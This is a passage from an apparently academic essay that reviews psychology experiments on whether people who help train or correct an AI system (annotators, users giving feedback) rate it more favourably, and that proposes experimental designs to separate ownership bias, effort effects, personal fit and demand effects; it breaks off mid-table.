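Other researchers have reported the IKEA effect for intangible things. Pelled (2023), in *When labor leads to persuasion*, lists music playlists, presentations and software, which are closer to an AI system than a storage box is. But some of the wider literature is weaker than it looks. Oishi, Nakazawa and colleagues (2023), in *Visualizing the IKEA effect*, scanned students' brains as they priced products they had assembled. Before the analysis, the researchers excluded the four of their 30 participants who priced those products lower than others. The remaining students were bound to favor their own work on average, so the study may provide evidence about what happens in the brain during the effect, but not about whether the effect exists.

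### Believing that one made it

An annotator can be wrong about whether she helped to train a particular model. In *How beliefs about self-creation inflate value in the human brain*, Koster, Sharot and colleagues (2015) tested whether believing that one made something is enough to make one value it more. Participants suggested retail prices for 80 Converse shoe designs, with an average customer in mind. They then assembled 40 of the designs on the company's website, following exact instructions, and watched videos of the other 40 being assembled the same way. Finally, they priced all the shoes again and said which ones they had made.

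Participants saw so many similar shoes that their memories were hardly better than guesses, and 47.5% of their answers were wrong. Prices rose more for shoes they believed they had made than for shoes they believed they had only watched, whether or not they were right. Actually making a shoe had no detectable effect.

Participants might have believed they had created a shoe because they had come to like it. They had not favored the shoes they later claimed when they priced them in the first session, but their tastes could have changed since then. Koster and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they labeled each shoe, just before it appeared, as one the participant had created or one she had watched. Half of these labels were false. Shoes labeled "you created" again gained more value, whether or not the label was true.

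Both experiments were small, with 19 and 26 people in the analysis, and the second result was borderline significant (p = 0.05). It was clearer among the 16 participants who had not suspected that the labels were unreliable. The experiment also can't rule out the simpler explanation that people who read "you created" a few seconds before naming a price may sense that the researchers expect a higher one.

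If the bias depends on people believing they helped train a model, their actual influence on it matters less than what they are told. A company that thanks a user for "helping to train" its new model could raise her rating of it even if her clicks changed nothing. A sham update should also be able to produce the bias. An annotator whose choices did shape the model would not show this bias if she didn't know they had.

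### Owning without making

People also overvalue things they own but did not make. In the best-known demonstration, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to some students, who then wanted about twice as much to sell them as other students would pay. Economists call this gap between selling and buying prices the endowment effect. The usual explanation is loss aversion, meaning that giving up a mug feels worse than getting one feels good. Merely owning an object also makes people find it more attractive, which is called the mere ownership effect.

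A user who rates her assistant in a questionnaire isn't giving it up, so loss aversion gives her no reason to score it higher, but mere ownership does. Morewedge and colleagues (2009) separated these two explanations of the endowment effect by including buyers who already owned an identical mug. These buyers had nothing to lose but still valued a mug about as highly as sellers did, which suggests that ownership was producing the effect.

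People tend to regard what they make as theirs, so making and owning usually go together. The museum experiments with foam monsters partly separated the two. Some children had to hand over the monster they had built and received a different one as a reward. They too came to value the monster they received above an identical one, although they hadn't made it. Other children learned before they started that their monster would stay on the museum wall. Their valuation of the monster they had built still rose by 0.92 coins, while their valuation of an identical one fell by 0.06. Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood take this as evidence that mere ownership doesn't explain the IKEA effect. They admit, though, that a child can still feel that a monster is hers after hearing that she can't take it home.

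That feeling is psychological ownership, the sense that something is "mine". The concept comes from research on employees, who can feel that a project or a company is theirs even if they don't legally own any of it. It suits AI systems well because neither annotators nor ordinary users own the models they help to train. Barth explains that Pierce, Kostova and Dirks argued that the feeling develops in three ways: people control the thing, come to know it intimately, or invest themselves in it.

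People who give feedback have very different amounts of control over the system. The office worker decides what counts as a work message and can see the assistant apply that decision. A user who writes standing instructions for a chat assistant has even more direct control. An annotator decides only which of two answers is better, and other people determine what the model learns from that choice. Control should therefore create the strongest sense of ownership in people who have their own system, and very little in people who label data for a shared one.

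Annotators might develop a sense of ownership by getting to know a model well. After reading thousands of its answers, an annotator knows its favorite phrases, its evasions and the kinds of question it gets wrong. But a held-out rater who evaluates the same model every day learns these things too, without having trained it. If familiarity creates the sense of ownership, comparing involved raters with equally experienced held-out raters would show no difference, even though both groups were biased. Knowing a model well also means knowing its faults, which may lower the rating even as the sense of ownership grows.

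People invest themselves in a system by giving it their time and effort, and also their tastes and values. A hobbyist who corrects his assistant until it writes the way he does has put a good deal of himself into it. Paid annotators generally follow the company's guidelines, so they may spend many hours on a model without putting in much that is personal. An expert who writes sample answers for the model to imitate is also paid, but is probably closer to the hobbyist in this respect.

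*Owning what one did not make* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ideas to people who use AI to produce texts and images. Hong, Li and colleagues argue that prompting, choosing and editing can make people feel that the output is theirs, as long as their decisions really shape it. This feeling applies to the output, not the system. A manager may feel strongly that a report is her own work but see the assistant that drafted it as just another office tool. Studies of how much people feel they own AI-assisted writing therefore provide little evidence about how those people would rate the model.

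### From a feeling of ownership to a higher rating

A feeling of ownership, however strong, counts as ownership bias only if it raises the rating. The best evidence that it does comes from the bracelet experiment. Students answered six questions about whether the bracelet felt like theirs. Those who had made one scored 3.77 on average, and those who had written an essay scored 1.58. In a statistical analysis of these two groups, the feeling of ownership accounted for a little over half of the difference in their bids. Pride accounted for practically none of it, contrary to an earlier finding by Mochon, Norton and Ariely.

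This evidence is fragile because the experimenters controlled whether students made a bracelet, but not how much ownership they felt. Based on the figures Barth publishes for each group, the correlation between felt ownership and bids was about 0.59 among the 19 ordinary makers, but about −0.33 among the 19 who finished a bracelet that might go into production. Both correlations are very uncertain in groups of this size, but one would not expect the sign to change if felt ownership reliably raised bids.

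The amount people say they would pay for a product can also change while their sense of owning it stays the same. In another experiment in Barth's dissertation, customers designed a thermos mug and then saw what other customers thought of it. Praise raised how much they said they would pay and criticism lowered it, but neither affected how strongly they felt the mug was theirs. A user who reads a harsh review of her assistant might likewise rate it lower but feel just as attached to it.

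Brunner, Gamm and Mill (2022), in *MyPortfolio*, found the opposite combination, in which attachment rose but valuation did not. They ran an online experiment with investment portfolios, whose only use is to make money. They randomly assigned each participant one of two target portfolios, which contained the same assets in different proportions. Participants built their portfolio by choosing assets and adjusting the weights until it matched the target's risk and return. Everyone then received both portfolios, valued them and traded them.

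This design removes most of the complications in the earlier experiments. Participants could not build a portfolio to their own taste. They owned both portfolios, so legal ownership could not favor either, and they had the same information about each. Because they valued both after the building task, any good mood or new respect for portfolio builders should have affected the two equally. The remaining difference was that participants had built one portfolio and not the other.

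Participants found the task fairly complex and effortful but enjoyable, and they were proud of having managed it. They felt significantly more attached to the portfolio they had built. But they valued it only 0.14% higher than the other one, compared with 63% for the storage boxes, and the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval was 0.54%. They did not expect better returns or lower risk from it, and they were no more reluctant to sell it after gains or losses.

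This result is much more precise than those of the earlier experiments, so it is good evidence that making something need not distort a person's judgment of it, even when she works hard, succeeds and becomes attached. The reason is less certain. One possibility is that a portfolio's stated risk and return leave less room for a flattering opinion than an origami frog, whose value nobody can look up. People may also keep sentiment out of financial decisions. A third possibility is that the participants didn't become biased because they only assembled a portfolio that someone else had specified. Brunner and colleagues mention evidence that investors who help to select their assets are less prone to panic selling, but choosing brings in personal preferences, which their experiment deliberately excluded.

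An AI system falls somewhere between the portfolio and the frog, depending on what the rater has to judge. The office worker may have seen enough results to estimate fairly accurately what share of messages her assistant sorted correctly, but she has no similar check on how much she says she likes it. The portfolio experiment suggests that helping to make the assistant and being attached to it would affect her liking more than her estimate of its accuracy. Preferences between two chat answers are probably closer to liking, except where the rater can check which answer is correct.

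## Telling an inflated rating from a better fit

A system that learns from one person's preferences should suit that person better than it suits others. If the office worker gave her email assistant an extra point because it suits her better, her rating is as accurate as her colleague's. Norton and colleagues removed personal fit by using standard products, but researchers who study real training can't do this, because the training is often meant to adapt the system to the user.

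Psychologists faced a similar problem when they studied whether choosing something makes people like it more, because people also choose things they already like. Most preference feedback for language models consists of choices, so the mistakes in this research and the methods that corrected them apply fairly directly to AI systems.

### How choices misled researchers

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had female students at the University of Minnesota rate eight products, supposedly for consumer research. As payment, each student chose between two of the products, then rated the products again. Ratings tended to rise for the product a student had picked and fall for the one she had turned down. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives and measure it by adding the rise to the fall. According to dissonance theory, people play down the faults of the chosen product and the attractions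 of the rejected one because both conflict with their decision. Dozens of later experiments with the same design, known as the free-choice paradigm, found the same effect.

If this explanation is right, every comparison an annotator makes could raise her opinion of the answer she picked. But Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argued that ratings of the chosen and rejected options would spread apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are imprecise, and a person's choice is further evidence of what she already preferred.

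Suppose 100 people rate two chat assistants, A and B, and all of them give both a 5. Half of them would actually rate A 5.5 and B 4.5, and the other half the reverse, but small errors in the first rating happened to hide this. Everyone then chooses one assistant. Eighty people pick the one they prefer, and 20 pick the other because they are careless or in a hurry. When they rate the assistants again, the errors cancel out on average, so the mean ratings match what people really feel.

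| Choice | People | Chosen assistant | Rejected assistant | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one they really prefer | 80 | 5 → 5.5 | 5 → 4.5 | +1 |
| The other one | 20 | 5 → 4.5 | 5 → 5.5 | −1 |

The average spread is (80 × 1 − 20 × 1) / 100 = 0.6 points. A researcher who compared this figure with zero would conclude that choosing had changed people's preferences, although no one's liking for either assistant changed. The spread would also be 0.6 if people chose after the second rating instead of before it. But if everyone chose by tossing a coin, 50 people would be in each row and the spread would be zero.

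Chen and Risen tested the objection by changing when people chose. Eighty students at the University of Chicago ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking, and their chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. The other half chose after the second ranking, and the prints they would go on to choose and reject had already moved apart by 1.75 places. Choosing can't have caused a change that came before it, so most of the effect in this experiment was an artifact. The remaining difference was well short of statistical significance.

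In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose, which should have given them more reason to justify the choice. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places for those who chose between the rankings and by 0.94 for those who chose afterwards. This time, choosing could have caused about half the effect, but the difference between the groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

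Many older studies had included a control group that made no choice, but this didn't solve the problem. Researchers often dropped the participants who chose the item they had originally rated lower, about a quarter of the total, whose ratings would have tended to move the other way. The control group contained similar people, but researchers couldn't identify them because they had made no choice. A company would make much the same mistake if it compared customers who were still using an assistant they had trained with everyone who had ever received a standard one, because many of the customers who disliked their trained assistant would already have left.

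Chen and Risen also gave a proof that the artifact must occur under three mild assumptions. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) shows that the theorem is wrong as stated, although it holds in a particular case. This makes the claim less general, but it doesn't affect the experimental finding that people's evaluations of the prints spread apart before anyone had chosen between them.

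In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated the standard experiment 10,000 times with imaginary participants whose preferences never changed. The ratings still spread apart, and far more after close choices than after easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, since a close choice leaves more to justify. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (2026) still describes the effect as robust and largest for difficult choices, but the simulation shows that a larger effect after difficult choices isn't evidence that preferences changed.

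### Evidence that choosing does change preferences

A random choice doesn't reflect what people like, so it removes the artifact. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, had people choose at random without realizing it. Twenty-one participants rated how happy they would be to vacation in each of 80 places. The experimenters then told them that the names of two of the places would flash on the screen too briefly to see consciously, and asked them to press a button for the one they preferred. The screen actually showed only meaningless symbols. After each choice, it displayed two destinations, with a star above the one the participant had supposedly picked.

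When participants rated the places again, their ratings rose for those they thought they had chosen, though by no more than about a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. Their ratings of the places they thought they had rejected did not fall. In two further experiments, a computer made the choice and participants only pressed a button to report it. Their ratings didn't change significantly, which suggests that people have to believe the choice was theirs, and that looking at a marked destination isn't enough.

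This was a small study of hypothetical vacations, but other controlled experiments support its finding. Izuma and Murayama combined four of them and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of experiments without proper controls. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 controlled studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no evidence that journals had favored positive results.

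Choosing probably does change preferences, but only about two-thirds as much as psychologists once thought. This conclusion still calls for caution because the 43 studies averaged only 51 participants, and the research on arguing against one's own opinion also looked solid until 39 laboratories tested it together.

It is also unclear whether the effect extends beyond the chosen item itself. The experiments measured how much people liked the thing they had chosen, but an annotator picks one answer and later rates a model that produces different ones. She might prefer the style of the answers she picked, or only think a little better of those particular answers, most of which she will never see again.

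### Choice blindness

Experimenters can also mislead people about what they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Including people who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%. Participants explained choices they hadn't made as confidently and in as much detail as real ones, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

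Some of these participants also came to like the face they had turned down. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose between the same pairs of faces twice. If the experimenter had handed them the photograph they chose the first time, they made the same choice again in 93% of cases. If he had swapped it for the one they rejected, they did so in only 57% of cases, or 44% when they hadn't noticed the swap. They then rated each face separately on a scale from 1 to 10, and scored the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the other without a swap, but only 0.2 points higher after one.

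The extra time people spent looking at the rejected face doesn't explain all of this. In a second experiment, the experimenter gave some participants the rejected photograph to look at for ten seconds without pretending that they had chosen it. These participants kept to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% after a swap. Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply either, because the experimenters decided which face people would believe they had chosen.

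Johansson and colleagues conclude that believing one has made a choice matters more than making it. This fits the shoe experiments by Koster and colleagues, in which prices rose for shoes that people believed they had assembled. But Johansson's participants also had to explain their supposed choice, and they may have persuaded themselves by coming up with reasons. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from the effect of believing one made the choice. Annotators who have to justify each comparison in writing might therefore become more attached to the answers they pick than those who only click.

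Wu (2026) tried a similar swap with preference annotation in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected under a heading that said they had chosen it. Participants did not object to 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One person had picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. She then defended the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate".

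This doesn't mean that 91% of preference data is wrong, since real annotation software doesn't swap people's answers. Nor does it show that the annotators changed their minds, because Wu didn't ask them to rate the answers or choose again. Nine annotators noticed the swap but didn't mention it until a questionnaire afterwards. Wu is right that silent detection makes no difference to the training data, but it does affect ownership bias, because an annotator who knows that the page is wrong has no reason to think the answer was her choice. Wu's result is most useful as a sign that researchers could mislabel AI outputs in an experiment without most participants complaining.

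### Defining an inflated rating

These experiments suggest a more exact definition. A rating is inflated if the same person, judging the same outputs, would have given a lower one had she not been involved in the training. The inflation is the difference between the two ratings:

$$\text{inflation} = R_{\text{involved}} - R_{\text{not involved}}$$

The same person rates the same outputs in both cases, so the personal fit is also the same and cancels out when one rating is subtracted from the other. A negative result means that involvement lowered the rating.

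Once the office worker has corrected her assistant, nobody can know how she would have rated the same outputs if she hadn't. Researchers can only assign people to conditions at random and compare the averages. They may find that involvement adds 0.4 points on average, but they can't conclude from this that her 6 should have been a 5.6.

An annotator's rating is hard to classify when she has come to like the style she spent months rewarding. Her rating is inflated by this definition, because she would have scored the same answers lower without the work. But she is reporting her opinion honestly, and she will go on enjoying the model. Her rating is a good guide to her own future satisfaction but not to other people's.

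It helps to split a rating into four parts:

$$R = Q + F + B + W$$

Q is the general quality of the outputs, as an average held-out rater would judge it. F is personal fit. B is the effect of the rater believing that the system is her own, and W is the effect of having done training work, whichever system she then rates. Inflation is B + W.

B corresponds to ownership bias. Effort justification mostly belongs there too, because praising a system doesn't justify people's work unless that work went into it. Researchers therefore can't tell from a positive B alone which of the two caused it. They could investigate by varying how long people work, since effort justification should grow with the hours while a sense of ownership might not.

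W can be positive or negative. Someone who has spent an hour looking for misfiled messages may spot errors that other people miss. Her standards may also fall because she has seen so many bad results, or rise because she has seen how well the system can perform. Fatigue could make her irritable or careless. Adding the parts together is a simplification, because they can affect one another. For example, believing that the system is hers might make her more forgiving of the errors she has learned to spot.

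### Sham updates, yoked observers and swapped labels

Three experimental designs separate these parts in different ways.

| Design | What is the same for both groups | What the difference in ratings measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sham update, with everyone giving feedback | Outputs and work | B, plus any belief that updates improve a system |
| Yoked observer, with a sham update | Outputs | B + W |
| Yoked observer, with real training | Outputs | F + B + W |
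| Swapped labels | Outputs and work | B |

A sham update, as in the face-detection study by Honeycutt and colleagues, leads only some of the people who give feedback to believe that the system learns from it. But people told that a system has been updated may expect it to be better, no matter who gave the feedback. A fairer comparison group would be told that the system had learned from someone else's feedback.

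A sham update also removes the experience of success, which Norton and colleagues think the IKEA effect requires. A study that uses a sham update could therefore miss a bias that would appear with a system that really learned.

A yoked observer sees exactly what a trainer sees, in the same order, but gives no training. The term comes from animal experiments in which one animal's actions determined what happened to both. This design controls for how many outputs and errors people have seen. Observers may pay less attention because they have nothing to do, so it is a good idea to give them a small task, as Sharot and colleagues did by having people report the computer's choices.

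When a system really adapts to its trainer, though, a yoked observer judges a system that learned someone else's preferences. The comparison then has the same flaw as comparing the office worker with her colleague. It works much better with a sham update, or for tasks such as detecting faces, where an output is right or wrong regardless of taste.

Swapping labels is the best way to study systems that learn people's preferences. Each participant trains a system, then rates either that system or someone else's, with a label that may be true or false about whose it is. The 2013 choice-blindness experiment is the closest precedent, because it contrasted what people had chosen with what they believed they had chosen.

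People may notice that a label is false, which weakens this design. A user who taught her assistant that messages about baseball are personal will be suspicious if "her" assistant files one under work. Excluding such people from the analysis would probably remove the ones whose own systems had learned the most distinctive preferences. This would repeat the mistake in the older free-choice studies, where researchers dropped people based on their choices. In their main analysis, Johansson and colleagues included the swaps that people had noticed, which avoided this problem but probably made the average effect look smaller.

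### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, each participant trains a writing assistant on her own preferences and then rates a set of outputs from 1 to 7. The outputs come from either her own assistant or another participant's, and they are labeled as coming from either her assistant or someone else's. The average ratings below are invented.

| | Told it is hers | Told it is another's | Effect of the label |
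|---|---|---|---|
| Really hers | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Really another's | 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| Effect of fit | 0.7 | 0.7 | |

People rate their own assistant 0.7 points higher than someone else's under either label, so personal fit adds 0.7 points. They rate any assistant 0.4 points higher when they believe it is theirs, so the bias B is 0.4. An ordinary study with truthful labels would have found only that people give their own assistant a 6.0 and other people's a 4.9. If the researchers treated the whole 1.1-point gap as bias, they would dismiss a real benefit, and if they treated it all as benefit, they would overstate that benefit by more than half.

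In this example the label has the same effect on both assistants' ratings, but in a real experiment the effects might differ. If people gave their own assistant 6.4 when told it was theirs, the label would add 0.8 points to its rating but still only 0.4 to the rating of someone else's. Perhaps they would trust the label more when the outputs seemed to confirm it. No single figure would then describe the effect of believing that a system is one's own.

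The label might also raise expectations as well as create a sense of ownership. Someone who hears that an assistant learned from her will expect it to suit her, and may therefore read its outputs more favorably. Researchers could check this by telling another group that the assistant had learned from a person with almost identical preferences. That would create the same expectation without suggesting that the assistant was theirs.

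Even then, the experiment would not measure W. Everyone in the table trained an assistant, so whatever the work did to their ratings affects all four averages and cancels out of every comparison. Measuring it requires a group that never trained an assistant. Suppose these people see as many outputs as the trainers did and then rate other people's assistants, correctly labeled, at 5.2. The trainers gave such assistants 4.9, so the work lowered their ratings by 0.3 points.

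When a person rates her own assistant and knows it is hers, the inflation is therefore 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. She gives it 6.0, and she would have given the same outputs 5.9 without any involvement. This assumes that the work makes her equally harsh toward her own assistant and other people's, which may not be true. If people who never trained anything had given 4.6 instead of 5.2, the work would have made trainers more generous, and the inflation would be 0.7.

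The four averages in the table are consistent with either result. They are also consistent with the effect of work outweighing the effect of ownership, which would make involved raters too harsh overall. Different balances between the two effects could produce higher ratings in one study, lower in another and no difference in a third.

### Ratings that people give to please the researcher

All of these designs rely on people saying what they think. But participants often try to guess what the researcher hopes for and adjust their answers to match, which psychologists call a demand effect. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured how strong this effect can be when people judge technology, in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*.

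Researchers interviewed auto rickshaw drivers and university students in Bangalore, India. In the first experiment, an interviewer played the same video clip on two identical phones and said that one used her new video player. Of the 200 participants, 103 thought the clip looked better on the phone she had linked to her player, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. The imbalance was greatest when a foreign interviewer spoke to rickshaw drivers through a translator. In that group, 35 people preferred the phone linked to her player and 7 preferred the other.

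In the second experiment, one clip was visibly worse, with a much lower resolution and half as many frames per second. When the interviewer didn't claim either player as her own, only 4 of 50 drivers preferred the bad clip. When the foreign interviewer said it came from her new player, 27 of 50 did. The effect was smaller among students, where the number who preferred the bad clip rose from 1 of 50 to 10 of 50.

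A single sentence from the interviewer led many of these participants to favor the worse product. They hadn't built, trained or chosen anything, so neither ownership nor effort can explain their answers. Some may have answered out of politeness, and others may have assumed that a researcher's new player must be better. The word "new" may also have influenced them.

Telling participants that "the system has now learned from your corrections" strongly hints that it should have improved, and participants who want to be helpful may say that it has. In the worked example, politeness could account for all of the 0.4 points that seem to come from ownership. Random assignment and false labels don't rule this out, because the label itself provides the hint.

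To test for a wish to please, researchers could tell some participants that the research team had trained the assistant. If these participants rated it as highly as people who believed they had trained it themselves, a wish to please would be enough to explain the result. Researchers can also pay participants for accurate estimates of the error rate, so that flattery costs participants money. Dell and colleagues mention a simpler precaution, suggested in a study of Indonesian health centers where patients were reluctant to criticize government staff, which is to ask people about events and behavior instead of opinions. The office worker might be too polite to give her assistant a 4, but she could say how many messages she had to move by hand last week.

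## Rating a system after correcting its errors

In one experiment that used a sham update, correcting a system's errors lowered people's ratings of it. Effort justification, a sense of ownership and politeness would all push ratings the other way. Other studies found less certain evidence of a drop in ratings, no effect or, when they used a different kind of question, higher trust.

### Drawing boxes around faces

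The 2026 face-detection study extends an earlier experiment by the same team. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had 153 online workers review three rounds of 30 images. One group deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told them the system would learn from these corrections between rounds. The other group only marked each result right or wrong, and expected their answers to go to the researchers at the end.

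The update was fake, and the researchers set the system's accuracy for each round in advance. For some participants, accuracy rose from 70% in the first round to 90% in the last. For others it stayed at 80%, and for the rest it fell from 90% to 70%. Everyone saw 18 errors in the 90 images. Participants estimated the system's accuracy after each round and rated their trust in it at the end.

In Honeycutt and colleagues' study, people who corrected the system's errors gave lower estimates of its accuracy (F(1,147) = 6.99, p < 0.01) and trusted it less (F(1,147) = 7.61, p < 0.01) than people who did not, whether or not it improved. These F values imply gaps of about 0.43 and 0.45 standard deviations, though each true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers had expected the result to depend on whether the system improved. They thought people who saw it improve would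 feel invested in it and trust it more, while people who saw no improvement would lose trust in it, much as team members lose trust in a leader who asks for their views and then ignores them.

Participants who saw the system's accuracy rise said it had improved, and the correctors among them agreed more strongly that it used their input properly than did correctors who saw constant accuracy. These correctors seem to have experienced the success that Norton and colleagues think the IKEA effect requires, yet there is no sign that it raised their trust. The experiment was too small to settle this. With about 25 people in each of its six groups, it could reliably detect that improvement changed the effect of correcting only if the change was very large, about 1.1 standard deviations.

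Personal fit can't explain the lower ratings after a sham update, but the correctors differed from the other group in three ways: they did more work, they believed the system was learning from them, and they waited 45 seconds between rounds for the supposed update.

### Separating the work from the belief

In the first of three experiments published in July 2026, Honeycutt and colleagues separated the work of correcting a system from the belief that it learns from feedback. Some of the 107 participants corrected boxes, and some only marked results. Within each group, some heard that the system was learning from them, and the rest heard that their answers were for quality control.

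Believing that the system learned had no detectable effect on estimated accuracy (F(1,103) = 0.17) or trust. The F value implies a difference in estimated accuracy of about 0.08 standard deviations, although the true difference could be as large as 0.46. This is close to a direct test of ownership bias, because people did the same work on the same outputs and differed mainly in what they believed about their influence on the system.

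It is a weak test, however, because many participants may not have believed what they were told about the updates. Those who heard about the updates rated the statement that the system correctly used their feedback at an average of 4.71 out of 7, where 4 is neutral. The standard deviation of 1.56 suggests that about four in ten were neutral or disagreed, although Honeycutt and colleagues take the average as confirmation that people on average believed the system was using their feedback.

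People who corrected boxes again gave lower estimates of accuracy than people who only marked results, but the difference was not quite significant (F(1,103) = 3.71). The printed p-value is 0.050, but this F value corresponds to about 0.057. Correcting had no significant effect on trust either. The groups differed significantly only in how they thought the system had changed over the three rounds, with correctors answering more negatively (F(1,103) = 3.95, p just under 0.05). In 2020, the same question had shown no difference between the groups.

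Honeycutt and colleagues state the result more strongly in their abstract, writing that when answers are objectively right or wrong, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved. That is a fair description of the 2020 experiment. In the 2026 experiment, the system never improved, and neither effect was significant.

The newer experiment is consistent with the older one. Its best estimate of the gap in estimated accuracy is 0.37 standard deviations, close to the earlier 0.43. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers reused two groups from 2020 and recruited only the other two, so about half of the 107 people contributed to both results.

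The reuse also makes it impossible to tell whether work and belief have a combined effect beyond their separate ones. For example, people might become attached only to a system they have both worked on and believe they have changed. The reused groups were the correctors who believed in the updates and the markers who didn't, so a test for a combined effect compares the two reused groups with the two new ones. Any change in the kind of people who signed up would therefore look the same as a combined effect. The separate estimates for work and belief don't have this problem, because each side of the comparison includes one reused group and one new group.

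### A task with more room for opinion

Honeycutt and colleagues suspected that the result depended on the task. In studies where people prefer systems they can influence, users are usually adjusting a system to their own tastes, not correcting undeniable mistakes. The researchers therefore ran two more experiments with a program that classified textbook passages as history or computer science. For each passage, the program showed the five words that contributed most to its decision.

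One group of participants believed they were only checking the program for quality control. A second group corrected its classifications and rated how relevant the five words were, and a third did the same but also replaced the words with their own choice of the best five. The last two groups heard that the program would learn from them, but its accuracy stayed at 80% in all three rounds of 15 passages. The second experiment included 144 online workers, and the third 94 students from a computer science department.

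In both experiments, giving feedback had no significant effect on estimated accuracy, on trust or on how relevant people found the program's words. The differences in estimated accuracy were about as large as chance alone would produce (F = 0.95 and 0.87). In the experiment with students, the degrees of freedom in the trust analysis fit 104 people, the number before the researchers excluded ten for inaccurate answers, so the analysis may include those ten by mistake.

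All the groups wrongly thought the program had become more accurate over the three rounds, including those who believed they were only doing quality control. Participants in the 2026 face-detection experiment had made the opposite mistake, thinking their system had become less accurate. In the second experiment everyone read the passages in the same order, so the program's later errors may have been harder to notice. The third experiment varied the order, and the illusion persisted but was weaker. The round accounted for about 17% of the variation in estimates in the second experiment and 4.5% in the third. Involvement didn't cause the illusion, since the quality-control group shared it. A developer who asked only the people giving feedback whether the program had improved would have received an encouraging but false answer, and might have wrongly attributed it to pride in their work.

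### How small an effect these experiments could detect

A nonsignificant result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect of a plausible size. The rough figures below assume groups of equal size, a simple comparison between two of them, and the usual significance level. "Reliably" means 80% of the time.

| Experiment (2026) | People per group compared | Smallest gap it could reliably detect | Chance of detecting a gap of 0.43 |
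|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | about 54 | 0.55 standard deviations | 60% |
| Text, fixed order | 48 | 0.6 standard deviations | 55% |
| Text, varied order | about 31 | 0.7 standard deviations | 40% |

None of the three could reliably have detected an effect as large as the one from 2020, and the true effect may well be smaller, as with the initiation experiments. If correcting a text classifier lowered ratings as much as correcting a face detector did in 2020, there would still be a little more than a one-in-four chance that both text experiments would miss it. They do make a large bias in either direction unlikely, but they could easily have missed inflation of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations.

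### Why correcting might lower ratings

Honeycutt and colleagues favor the explanation that correcting errors makes them more memorable. A participant who only marks results clicks once per image. A corrector also has to delete or draw boxes, but only when the system is wrong, so she spends a disproportionate share of her time on the six errors in a round rather than the 24 correct images. When she later estimates the system's accuracy, the errors come to mind more easily and she overestimates how common they were. This would fit the finding that correcting errors seemed to lower accuracy estimates, while the belief made no difference.

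They also suggest that people may have marked the system down because correcting it annoyed them. None of these experiments measured which images people remembered, so both explanations remain possible. A further experiment could distinguish them by having people do equally tedious work on the correct images, such as tracing every box that was already right. The gap should shrink if memorable errors are the cause, because the errors would no longer stand out, and grow if annoyance is the cause.

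The people who only marked results may have overlooked more errors. The researchers kept anyone who recognized at least 75% of the errors, and a person who missed a quarter of the six errors in a round would honestly conclude that the system was 85% accurate. If correctors looked more carefully, their lower estimates would be closer to the truth. The published tests show that the groups differed in 2020, but not which group was more accurate.

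These experiments provide little evidence against effort justification because participants did so little work. The 2020 task took about 14 minutes and involved 18 corrections, and participants were paid.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the text experiments showed no such effect because the feedback was more a matter of opinion. Drawing a missing box around a face feels like fixing a faulty machine's mistakes, while choosing the most important words in a passage may feel more like teaching the machine to think as one does. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because it comes from comparing separate experiments, which also differed in the material, the length of the session and, in one case, the kind of participant. In addition, only the text program displayed reasons for its decisions. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity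 within a single experiment.

Even the text task was only partly subjective. People could disagree about the best five words, but each passage clearly came from a history book or a computer science book, and participants estimated how often the program got the source right. A better test would use one system and change only the kind of feedback. For example, some people could correct an email assistant as it sorts messages by the sender's employer, which is a matter of fact, while others correct the same assistant as it sorts them by importance, which is largely a matter of opinion.

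### Training on the hardest cases

In the face-detection experiments, correctors and markers saw the same images. But in practice, people who train a system often see an unrepresentative selection of its work. In active learning, they label the cases where the model is least certain. Teso and Kersting (2018) point out in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* that the model is likely to be wrong about these cases, so seeing them gives users little reason to trust it.

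*In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) measured how much this selection affects later judgments. In the study, 605 online workers checked a program's labels on 25 pictures of dogs, supposedly to teach it to tell two similar breeds apart. A progress bar then ran for about ten seconds to simulate an update. Participants next accepted or changed the program's labels on 25 new pictures, an even mixture of easy and hard ones, and answered questions about trust. The researchers had identified the hard pictures by having other people label them beforehand.

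| Pictures seen in training | Labels changed afterward | Trust at the end (1 to 7) |
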